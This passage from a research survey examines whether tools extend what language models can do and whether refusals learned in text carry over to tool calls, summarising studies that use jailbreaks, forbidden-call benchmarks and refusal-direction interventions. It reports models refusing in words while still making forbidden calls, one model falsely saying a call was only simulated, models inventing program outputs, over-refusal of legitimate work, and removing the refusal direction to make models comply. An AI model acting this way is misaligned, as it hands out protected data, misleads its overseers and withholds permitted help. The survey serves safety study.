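The threshold reflects how many attempts people are willing to run. A solution that a model finds once in a million attempts has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand.

Wu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning expands a model's empirical support by comparing models before and after training, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some benchmarks. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised a small model's accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%. But with 2,048 attempts, both versions solved every puzzle, so the training had made an existing ability reliable. Across about 3,400 questions in mathematics and other subjects, a second version of the trained model solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. At least in models of this size, then, training has a strong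 tendency to stay within what the base model could already solve, though it sometimes goes further.

### What a tool call adds

Lin and Xu prove that a tool can take a model beyond this limit. They compare a text-only model with a system that gives the same model a tool. Their theorem states that, for some threshold ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of the text-only model is a strict subset of the system's. The system can produce everything the model could produce alone, plus some correct solutions that the model could not.

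A model with a tool can still write anything it could write without one, because it can always decline to call the tool. It gains something when a problem's solution includes H(x), where H is a random oracle that the tool lets it query. A random oracle is an imaginary function that assigns each input a random string of m bits and returns the same string whenever it gets the same input. A model without access to H can't work out the string by reasoning, so it has to guess, and each guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the model with the tool writes a full solution with probability p, the text-only model writes it with probability p × 2⁻ᵐ.

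With m = 256, a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. A model making a trillion guesses a second for the age of the universe would have roughly one chance in 10⁴⁷ of finding the string. A model with the tool gets it in one call. If it then finishes the solution half the time, the solution is in the system's empirical support but outside the text-only model's for any sensible threshold.

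The random oracle makes this easy to prove because its outputs have no pattern to learn. Random oracles idealise real hash functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published procedure made of simple steps, so a model could in principle work through it in writing. The figure of 10⁻⁷⁷ applies only if the model has to guess.

Most tools also return results that a well-informed model can partly predict. Consider the drug company's toxicity predictor again, and suppose the user's file holds 1,000 molecules. A model that has read a lot of chemistry might correctly name several of the ten most poisonous, whereas a blind guess would almost never name all ten, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten molecules from the file. The tool adds only the part of the answer that the weights can't predict. Lin and Xu make a similar point about search engines, whose advantage over a text-only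 model grows with the remaining uncertainty about the result.

The other half of the proof shows only that a model could ignore its tool. A real model may not behave as if the tool weren't there. It gives some probability to tool calls, and the tool's description changes its input, so the probability of a good text-only solution can fall below the threshold. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports that three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models became less accurate on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, when given access to Python without training in how to use it. Their accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, from 66.0% to 58.0%, and from 51.3% to 39.5%. The first two models hardly ever called Python, so its availability alone seems to have disrupted their reasoning.

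### Token budgets

A text-only model can sometimes work through a computation in words instead of guessing, but Lin and Xu argue that this often takes too much text. Models read and write in tokens, which are short fragments of words, and can handle only a limited number of them at once. A Python loop that checks ten million cases takes a few dozen tokens to write, and a loop that checks ten billion takes about the same. Checking ten million cases in words would take 100 million tokens, even at ten tokens a case. Lin and Xu's experiments allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens.

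They define a strategy as being in a model's feasible support, under a budget of B tokens, if the model has some chance of carrying it out within that budget. The budget covers the prompt, the model's own text, and the tool's input and output. For any budget, a large enough problem makes the written-out version of a strategy too long while the program still fits, so a model with a code interpreter has a strictly larger feasible support than the same model without one.

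In one example, the task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another fits inside a certain circle. The model used geometry to reduce the question to an equation, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs and returned 940. A text-only model could have found the same equation, but it would then have had to check the pairs one at a time or find a way to avoid doing so.

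That last possibility limits what the theorem shows, because the theorem compares strategies rather than problems. A text-only model can't add the whole numbers from one to ten million one by one, but it can get the total, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line with a formula that schoolchildren learn. The argument is also based on token counts and leaves out running time. Python can't search through 2²⁵⁶ possibilities either, so the interpreter extends the model's abilities only to computations that a computer can finish.

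Lin and Xu's extension of their argument to external memory raises a more serious problem for using this result to support the gap view. An algorithm that needs more working space than the token budget allows becomes feasible once a tool can store the intermediate results. By this reasoning, a blank notepad expands a model's feasible support, although it contains no skill or knowledge. The theorem therefore shows that the system can do more, but not that the extra competence came from the tool.

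The code interpreter is a mixed case. In the polygon problem, the model knew the method and wrote the program, and the interpreter ran it quickly and exactly. If someone asked the model to write a harmful program, it could judge the program by its purpose and steps. When a model calls a toxicity predictor, the method is inside the tool. Both tools expand what the model can do, but the argument for the gap view is much stronger for the predictor.

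### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

For tools that supply knowledge, Houliston and colleagues prove a limit on what weights can store. A model with P parameters, each stored in b bits, can take at most 2 to the power bP different states. To be able to memorise any possible database, it needs a different state for each one. Suppose the database lists N people, and each attribute, such as birthplace, has V possible values. Counting the possible databases and taking logarithms gives

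P ≥ (N / b) × (the sum of log₂ V over all attributes)

The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts. In the paper's experiments, each invented person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person. The paper cites an empirical estimate that language models store around two bits per parameter. At that rate, each person takes about 16 parameters, or four per fact.

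Looking facts up has no such limit. Houliston and colleagues describe a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that copies the name and attribute from a question into a database query and then copies the result into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes, not the number of people, so the same model would work with a database of a thousand people or a billion.

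An experiment tested this by searching for the smallest model, between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, that could recall at least 95% of the facts in a database. Models that had to memorise the facts needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. Models that could query the database needed no additional parameters beyond around 1,000 facts, once they had learned to write general queries. Memorising took fewer parameters when members of the same family shared attributes. Unrelated facts are the hardest kind to store, much as a random oracle is the hardest kind of function to predict.

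For large models, the bound is seldom the reason a fact is missing from the weights. By the same estimate, an eight-billion-parameter model could hold these four facts about some 500 million people. A company's customer records would fit easily, but the model lacks them because nobody trained it on them.

But when Houliston and colleagues trained existing models to memorise up to 50,000 facts, the models got worse at an unrelated test of choosing plausible sentence endings, and the smaller ones declined most. Teaching the models to query a database instead took fewer than 20 training steps once the database was large enough. It had little effect on their scores on that test or on the probabilities they gave to words in ordinary text. This suggests that a model can gain access to a database while keeping most of its trained habits, although the researchers did not test refusals.

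### Correct tools and good questions

Both proofs idealise the tool. Lin and Xu assume that it always returns the same output for the same input, but they argue that this is only a convenience. Search results change from day to day and still contain information that a model could not have guessed. The assumption that the tool is correct matters more, because a model that copies its answers from a database also copies the database's errors. The guarantee of perfect recall therefore holds only if the records are right.

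The proofs also assume that the model knows what to ask the tool. In the hash problem this is obvious because the task is to compute H(x), but real problems rarely specify the right query. In an example from *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, a Qwen3 model with access to Python had to count a set of arrangements. It reasoned in text until it got 75.625, which can't be right for a count. It then called Python once, with a program that contained the same mistaken assumptions as its reasoning. The program rounded the result down, and the model answered 75.

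The researchers also trained a version of this model, TRICE-30B, to use Python well. It applied the same counting method but used Python throughout, feeding each result into the next step, and found the correct answer of 88. Python worked properly both times, so the outcome depended on the model's judgment about mathematics. This somewhat supports the idea that a model can govern a tool that exceeds it. But a model that is better at mathematics would not necessarily be more careful about harm.

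### Success with and without Python

Lin and Xu tested their theory on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems with Python, then measured how often it solved a problem at least once in k attempts. The tests included AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and 512 especially difficult problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems.

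| Attempts | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2025, with Python | Omni-MATH, text only | Omni-MATH, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 72.6% | 87.9% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| 64 | 79.8% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On the Omni-MATH problems, eight attempts in text did about as well as one with Python. That part of the gain looks like ability the model already had, which the tool let it reach in fewer attempts. But 256 attempts in text still fell slightly short of eight with Python. When each version had 256 attempts, 15.4% of all the problems were solved only with Python and 1.8% only in text.

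Lin and Xu conclude that Python breaks a "capability ceiling", but the text-only model's score was still rising when the experiment stopped at 256 attempts. It had gained 2.6 percentage points since 128 attempts. If it kept gaining that much with every doubling, it would match the Python result after roughly 10,000 attempts. The score might well level off before then, but the experiment didn't run long enough to tell.

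The comparison may also mix the effects of Python and training, because the paper labels its text-only model as plain Qwen3-8B, while the other model had extra reinforcement learning. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by testing a base model with and without code, alongside versions trained by reinforcement learning with and without code, on 60 AIME problems. Running code increased the chance of success within k attempts. Reinforcement learning helped when attempts were few, but as k grew, the base models caught up with or overtook the trained ones. So the tool appears to add something that this kind of training does not.

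To test whether Python helps only by doing the arithmetic, Lin and Xu had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far each Omni-MATH problem could be solved by a standard algorithm. Python helped most on the problems that were easiest to program, but it still gave an advantage of about 9% at 256 attempts on the least computational ones. The transcripts suggest that the model used Python to experiment. In one problem, it guessed from a simple case that the answer was √3, tried other cases numerically, and then worked out an algebraic argument. But these tests check only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a number that it found by experiment and never proved.

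Calling the tool more often did not help by itself. Changing the training to reward earlier use of Python raised the average number of code runs per problem from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

TRICE-30B allows a cleaner comparison, because its developers published scores for the same weights with and without Python. On BeyondAIME it scored 71.0% without Python and 82.5% with it. On APEX 2025, a set of olympiad problems that most open models fail to solve, its score rose from zero to 16.7%. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* also gives a BeyondAIME score of 76.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model working in text alone. On BeyondAIME, a larger model without tools therefore achieved about half the gain that Python gave TRICE-30B.

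### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

The software around a model, called a harness, can greatly improve its performance without adding any outside competence. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

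The harnesses differ in how much of its earlier work the model can use. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that less is lost. It contains no information about the games and no program that plays them, so the gain came from eliciting ability already latent in the weights. The two harnesses' best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large at every setting. At high reasoning effort, for example, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

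OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same effect.

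By the definition of feasible support, this harness expands what Astra can do, just as a notepad would. But the case does little to weaken the gap view, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the second harness brought Astra closer to its training conditions. The case does support part of the system view, because whoever set up the harness determined how much of Astra's ability would show. Astra never decided whether to have a better memory, and its trained judgment gave it no reason to refuse one.

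Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make a new model's weights seem responsible for an entire gain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The change of model therefore accounts for about 55 percentage points of the gain, and the change of harness for the other 37.

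In a further test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code. Astra wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, deal with moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. The know-how in these tools came from Astra's weights, and the sandbox only ran them, though ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

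### When competence moves into the weights

A tool may exceed one model's weights but not another's, because training can put some of the tool's competence into the weights. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text does this poorly, for the reasons Wu and colleagues give. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate solutions from elsewhere, can add more. Wu and colleagues tried both methods on the same model and the same problems. With 256 attempts per question, the model trained by imitation solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the one trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer on four of them.

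A model can also learn by imitating records of another model using a tool. After its training with Python, TRICE-30B outperformed the original Qwen3 model even without tools, scoring 71.0% on BeyondAIME compared with 65.9%. Some of Python's contribution may have moved into the weights, but the training also included text-only solutions and reinforcement learning on difficult problems, either of which could explain the improvement.

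In the same project, the researchers trained a smaller model only on examples that used Python, and its accuracy without Python fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. According to *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, the model kept writing programs, made up their outputs, and continued from the invented results until it ran out of tokens. It had learned to rely on an interpreter without learning to work out a program's output itself. Adding text-only examples to the training brought its accuracy back up to 49.0%.

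Some competence is unlikely to move from the tools into the weights. Training can't keep a model up to date with a bank balance that changes every day, and long exact computations will still take too many tokens unless the model learns a shortcut. Specialist predictors are less certain, since a developer could train a language model on many of a predictor's outputs and hope that it learns the pattern.

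Where competence does move into the weights, safety training can cover it, but access controls on tools, which the system view relies on, offer less protection. If the drug company restricts who may run its toxicity predictor, that protects against misuse only while the model can't make the same predictions unaided. Once a newer model can, preventing misuse depends more on the model's own refusal.

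## Whether refusals learned in text carry over to tool calls

Refusal training mostly rewards written refusals, so a model may learn to refuse in writing without learning to withhold a tool call. Three studies from 2026 suggest that refusals carry over to tool calls only partly. Models usually call tools less often for harmful requests than for harmless ones, but they still make many calls for requests they refuse in writing. The number of these calls depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

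The tools in these studies let the model reach things, such as patient records, or give it knowledge, such as the text of a web page. None of the studies tested a working tool that gives the model a skill.

### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted how often a model refuses a request in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, the model had four or five tools that returned invented records, and a user asked for data that the model was not supposed to retrieve. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used a jailbreak, which is a request phrased to get around the model's training, for example by asking it to play a character who ignores rules.

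To score the runs, one fixed program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions, and another searched the model's final reply for refusals and for the invented personal data. A run counts as a GAP case if the model attempts a forbidden call but its final reply refuses the request and reveals none of the personal data. If the reply reveals the data after a forbidden call, the run counts as a leak.

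Each scenario ran under three versions of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The neutral version instructed the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety version added three sentences instructing it to check that a call was authorised, to leave sensitive data alone unless it had permission, and to explain itself if it could not comply. The third version encouraged the model to call tools early and often. Including repeats, there were 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 with harmful requests and the rest with legitimate requests for comparison.

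Even with the safety instructions, every model still produced some GAP cases. There were 219 in total, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 harmful-request runs under those instructions. Forbidden calls without a written refusal were several times as common. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of contradiction, under the instructions that encouraged tool use. It refused in writing in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. Under the same instructions, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

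These figures need careful interpretation because the scoring uses the model's final reply, which comes after all its tool calls. A model could look up a record, see that it contains private data, and decline to share it. That would count as a GAP case even though the refusal prevented the disclosure. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the query is already a violation, since in a real deployment the data leaves its source as soon as the call runs. They add that 167 of the 219 cases involved exactly one forbidden call, which they think is hard to explain as exploration. But a single forbidden call would also be expected from a model that looked up a record and then decided not to share it.

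The share of runs with no forbidden call at all is a more direct measure of safety:

| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety instructions | Instructions encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

*Share of harmful-request runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call, from Cartagena and Teixeira.*

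Claude's lead comes mostly from runs in which it made no tool calls. Under neutral instructions, this happened in 74% of its runs, compared with 7% of DeepSeek's. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The researchers conclude that Claude's advantage comes from avoiding tools, not from better judgment. That may be too harsh, because a model should make no call in response to most of these requests. Avoiding tools would be a failure of judgment only if Claude were just as reluctant to use them for legitimate work. DeepSeek's odd improvement in the last column has a similar cause. When told to make more calls, it made fewer of every kind, and nobody has explained why.

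To explain the GAP cases, Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that a model's text and its tool calls come from partly separate decision processes, and that refusal training mainly changed the one that produces text. As evidence, they describe runs in which GPT-5.2 masked private values in its reply while its tool calls included them in full. But a tool often needs the real value to work, so a model might mask the reply because it has learned a rule about what to display. The two processes also can't be very separate, because adding three sentences of ordinary text raised GPT-5.2's safe share in the table from 31% to 73%. Its decisions about tool calls therefore respond to written statements about what is allowed.

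In one transcript, Claude failed in a different way. It recognised that the user was attempting a jailbreak and wrote that it should not help anyone get round security, but then requested four secret credentials. It reasoned that the tools' own access controls would stop the request if the user lacked permission. The harness did block the calls in that run, but nothing would have stopped them in a deployment where the developer had relied on Claude to refuse.

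In a third of the runs, the harness checked each call against fixed rules, blocked the forbidden ones, and removed personal data from tool results. Under neutral instructions, this reduced leaks in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than 10 to 13 points. The experiment also had little chance of finding a deterrent effect, because a model learned of the rules only when one of its calls failed, and by then the attempt had already been counted. The drop in leaks is good evidence for the system view, because the outcome improved without a detectable change in the models' behavior.

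### The same request with and without tools

Another way to test for carry-over is to make a request in ordinary chat, then make it again when the model has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: one for chat without tools, one with tools, and one with tools plus added pressure or a jailbreak. The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls, such as a request for protected health data or a transaction with no approval number. The harness recorded the calls but did not run them.

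Their main measure, conditioned divergence, considers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call for 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%. Across the five models, conditioned divergence ranged from 10% to 52% without added pressure.

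This measure leaves out requests that a model accepted in chat, so it doesn't penalise a model for being permissive in general. Those requests are still useful for comparison, because if refusals didn't carry over at all, a model would make unsafe calls just as often for requests it had refused in chat as for requests it had accepted. The paper publishes enough detail to calculate both rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call rate, if refused in chat | Unsafe call rate, if not refused in chat |
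|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

*The first two columns of figures come from Gupta and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their rates.*

Every model makes unsafe tool calls less often on requests it refuses in chat. The rate is roughly half as high for Llama and Gemma, but falls only from 62% to 52% for Qwen. A refusal in chat therefore helps predict what the model will do with tools, but often only weakly. Part of the difference may arise because models are more likely to refuse the most blatant requests in both settings, though that would itself be a form of carry-over.

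Command-R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but this is not a sign of good judgment. Every one of those calls was unsafe, and the model also called a tool for only 40% of legitimate requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison changes the wording of the prompts as well as the model's access to tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts ask for particular ones. An instruction to run a named lookup with certain options sounds more like routine office work than a plain request for someone's private records does, so the wording may explain some of the divergence. A cleaner experiment would keep the wording identical and change only the list of available tools.

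Cartagena and Teixeira's results suggest that naming the tool is at most part of the explanation. They wrote each request in two forms, one that named the tools and one that gave only the goal. The wording affected only GPT-5.2, whose share of safe runs was about 10 percentage points lower when the request named the tools. But all their models had tools in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tool access either.

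Most of the failures did not depend on a clever attack. Adding pressure raised conditioned divergence from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models.

Some of the unsafe calls may have been meant only as demonstrations. In one transcript, Gemma refused to retrieve a privileged legal file, offered to show how it would use the search tool, and said it had only simulated the call. But it had produced a valid request for the file, which a live harness would have run. Small models may not reliably distinguish between showing a call and making one. This would be a different problem from a lack of concern about harm, although the file would be exposed either way.

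### What happens when the model makes no call

A model that withholds a tool call can still help with a request by answering from its weights. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured both whether models made the call and how harmful their final responses were. Seven open models, with between 3 and 12 billion parameters, each had a single tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a relevant page, and the model decided whether to fetch the page before seeing any of its text. GPT-4o then rated the final response for harm, whether or not the model had made the call.

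The researchers split the overall rate of harmful responses according to the call decision:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

The first term is harm that comes through the tool, and the second is harm that comes from the weights alone. Mistral-7B shows why the second term matters. It fetched the page for only 23 of the 296 requests, or 7.8%, and all 23 responses were harmful. A test that counted only harm through the tool would therefore give it a score of 7.8%, the lowest of the seven models. But of the 273 requests for which it made no call, it gave a harmful answer to 176, or 64.5%. Putting these figures into the formula gives

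P(harm) = (0.078 × 1.00) + (0.922 × 0.645) = 0.078 + 0.595 ≈ 0.67

The figure is 67.2%, the third highest of the seven. Mistral-7B's tendency not to use the tool had almost nothing to do with refusing to help.

Harmful answers given without a tool call added an average of 11.2 percentage points to the rate of harm across the seven models. Most of that came from Mistral-7B, and the average for the other six was about 3 points. The two smaller Llama models never gave a harmful answer without fetching the page, and when Llama-3.1-8B did not make the call, it was refusing.

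The formula also suggests that carry-over matters more for a tool that supplies skill than for one that fetches web pages. Mistral-7B could give a harmful answer without the page because its weights already contained enough to do so. A model that cannot predict toxicity on its own could offer little to a user who wanted the most poisonous molecules in a file. The second term would then be close to zero, and the call decision would determine nearly all the harm that came through the model. This is an inference from the formula, since Nawal and colleagues did not test such a tool.

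All seven models often gave harmful responses after a call, from 51% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B to 100% for Mistral-7B, with an average of 74.5%. Counting only responses with explicitly prohibited content lowers the average to 59.5%, with the largest drops in the two small Llama models. The pages the models read after the call were relevant to the harmful requests, so some of the harm may come from those pages rather than from the decision to make the call.

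### Evidence that refusals do carry over

Nawal and colleagues also asked each model to summarise the same web pages, with no harmful purpose. All seven fetched the page at least 95% of the time. For the harmful requests, their rates ranged from 8% to 90%. The web address was identical in each pair, so the models were responding to what the user wanted. Three closed models showed the same pattern:

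| Model | Fetched the page for a harmful request | Fetched the page for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 99% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 38% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 100% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 90% | 100% |

*Selected models from Nawal and colleagues.*

Some kind of judgment clearly influences whether the three closed models call the tool, but Hermes-3 and Mistral-Nemo fetched the page nearly as often for harmful requests as for harmless ones.

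A model might produce this difference just by avoiding alarming topics, so the researchers also wrote harmless requests about the same topics, such as requests for educational or protective information. Six of the seven open models fetched the page almost every time, so the topic alone did not stop them. Mistral-7B fetched it for only a third of these requests, consistent with how little it used the tool in general.

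In a further experiment, the researchers split each of 147 harmful requests into a topic, such as a controlled substance; an operation, such as explaining how to produce it; and a detail that made the request more specific, such as asking for step-by-step instructions. They used GPT-4o to replace or remove the parts in every combination, giving eight versions of each request. On average, the seven open models fetched the page for 86% of requests with all three parts neutral, 85% when only the harmful topic was present, and 49% with the original request. Averaged over all the combinations, the operation changed the call rate by 19 percentage points, the topic by 8, and the added detail by 7. The operation also had the largest effect in the three closed models, at 23 to 51 points.

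This is fairly good evidence for the judgment view, which holds that a model can judge a call by its purpose. The evidence would be stronger if people had written the altered requests. Replacing "produce" with "describe" changes the vocabulary as well as the purpose, and Nawal and colleagues accept that they can't tell which change the models responded to. A model that had only learned to refuse requests containing certain verbs could produce the same result.

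Safety instructions also affect tool calls, as they did for GPT-5.2. When Nawal and colleagues added a warning to the system prompt and discouraged unsafe use in the tool's description, the rate of calls for harmful requests fell by an average of 14 percentage points across six models. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, safety instructions lowered Gemma's conditioned divergence from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. A developer can't assume that a warning that works well for one model will work as well for another.

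In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, 33.6% of the calls that models made for harmful requests also came with a written refusal in the same turn. The rate was 47% for Mistral-Nemo and zero for Mistral-7B. The models wrote these refusals before seeing the page, so they could not have looked first and then declined, a possibility that complicates the GAP cases.

The most direct test is to give a model more refusal training in text alone and see whether its tool calls change. Nawal and colleagues trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers, none of which involved a tool. The rate of tool calls on new harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo. These three models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of the harmless requests, so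 they had not simply stopped using the tool.

That result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the gap view, in which what a model learns in text never affects whether it calls a tool. Hermes-3 and Mistral-Nemo, which improved the most, were also the two models that had barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so part of their original problem may have been too little refusal training of any kind.

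The same training went badly in the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its call rate for harmless requests also fell, to 81%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating fragments of tool calls. The experiment used one training recipe and one run per model, so a different recipe might have worked better. The results show that refusals learned in text can carry over to tool calls, but they don't let us predict when they will.

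### The refusal direction

Researchers can also look inside open models to see whether the signal behind written refusals is active when a model decides on a tool call. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Andy Arditi and colleagues found earlier that refusal in chat depends largely on a single direction in these activations, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Adding the pattern made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them accept harmful ones.

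To find this refusal direction in their five models, Gupta and colleagues recorded the activations just before each model responded. They averaged these over harmful chat prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. A new prompt's refusal activation is a single number that measures how strongly its activations point along this direction.

In four of the five models, all but Llama, the refusal activation was lower when the same harmful request came with tools. In all five, prompts that led to unsafe calls tended to have lower activations. Depending on the model, a random prompt that led to an unsafe call had a lower activation than a random prompt that did not in 76% to 86% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

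Tools seem to weaken the refusal signal, but this appears to explain only some of the unsafe calls in most of the models. To check, the researchers set the activation for each tool prompt back to its value for the matching chat prompt and ran the model again. If the weaker signal were the full explanation, most of the unsafe calls should have disappeared, but only 13% did in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command-R. In Gemma 90% disappeared, but it had made unsafe calls on only about 13% of prompts before the change. Llama's result is harder to interpret because its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 61% here and 29% in the main comparison.

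When restoring the signal worked, it usually did so by stopping the model from calling any tool. Of the calls that models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The refusal direction thus seems to affect whether a model acts more than how carefully it acts. Turning the signal up further removed nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama, but it also removed about 90% of the calls for harmless requests.

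Gupta and colleagues may not have isolated refusal in every model. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction made the models refuse harmful chat requests more often, when it should have made them refuse less. Arditi and colleagues also recommend checking that removing the direction leaves a model's ordinary responses mostly unchanged, and at the layers Gupta and colleagues used, only Command-R passed this check. If restoring the direction doesn't prevent unsafe calls, that could therefore mean that refusal plays a small part in the call decision, or that refusal is spread over several directions and the experiment restored only one.

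The link between low activation and unsafe calls may also be less informative than it appears. Nawal and colleagues trained one classifier on their models' internal activations and another on only the characters in the user's request, and the two were about equally good at flagging calls made for harmful requests. A signal inside the model can predict an unsafe call simply because it reflects the request, even if it plays no part in the decision.

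Experiments that change the signal give better evidence, and their results differ by model. Nawal and colleagues derived their own direction for written refusals from prompts without a tool, then adjusted it at the point where each model decided whether to call one. Compared with a random change of the same size, this reduced calls for harmful requests by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 33 in Hermes-3 and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. It increased them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B and had no clear effect in the other three models. The researchers chose the strength of the adjustment separately for each model, so they treat these results as exploratory. Still, Mistral-Nemo and Hermes-3 responded most, just as they did to refusal training in text. In those two models, written refusals and call decisions seem to share many of the same internal mechanisms.

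### Misuse tests on the newest models

The internal experiments require open weights, and most of the open models in these studies are small and much less capable than the strongest models. Their developers publish their own tests in system cards, which describe a model's safety testing at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of harmful requests to agents, which scores the model's actions as well as its final reply. The test conversations resemble difficult cases from real use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising potential harm in these requests and at avoiding harmful actions.

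OpenAI also runs a separate monitor for misaligned behaviour on all of Astra's tool use in its products, and says this takes significant computing power. It calls the model's alignment its main protection and monitoring an additional layer, so its approach combines the judgment view with the system view.

Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, its programming agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses legitimate requests more often. In conversations, Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models, such as by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. Asking early matters more when a model has tools, because a tool call may already have done harm by the time the model asks.

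Newer models don't always do better. On coding and computer-use safety tests, Anthropic places Mythos 5 between its Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview models. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a second-hand account of Anthropic's results, reports how often models without extra safeguards refused malicious computer-use tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of them, about the same as Opus 4.5, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 77.7%.

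A single model's results can also vary with the set-up. According to a news story, *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious requests in one test of agentic coding but did worse when Anthropic tested it in Claude Code. One test's requests may have been harder, so the set-up is only one possible reason for the difference.

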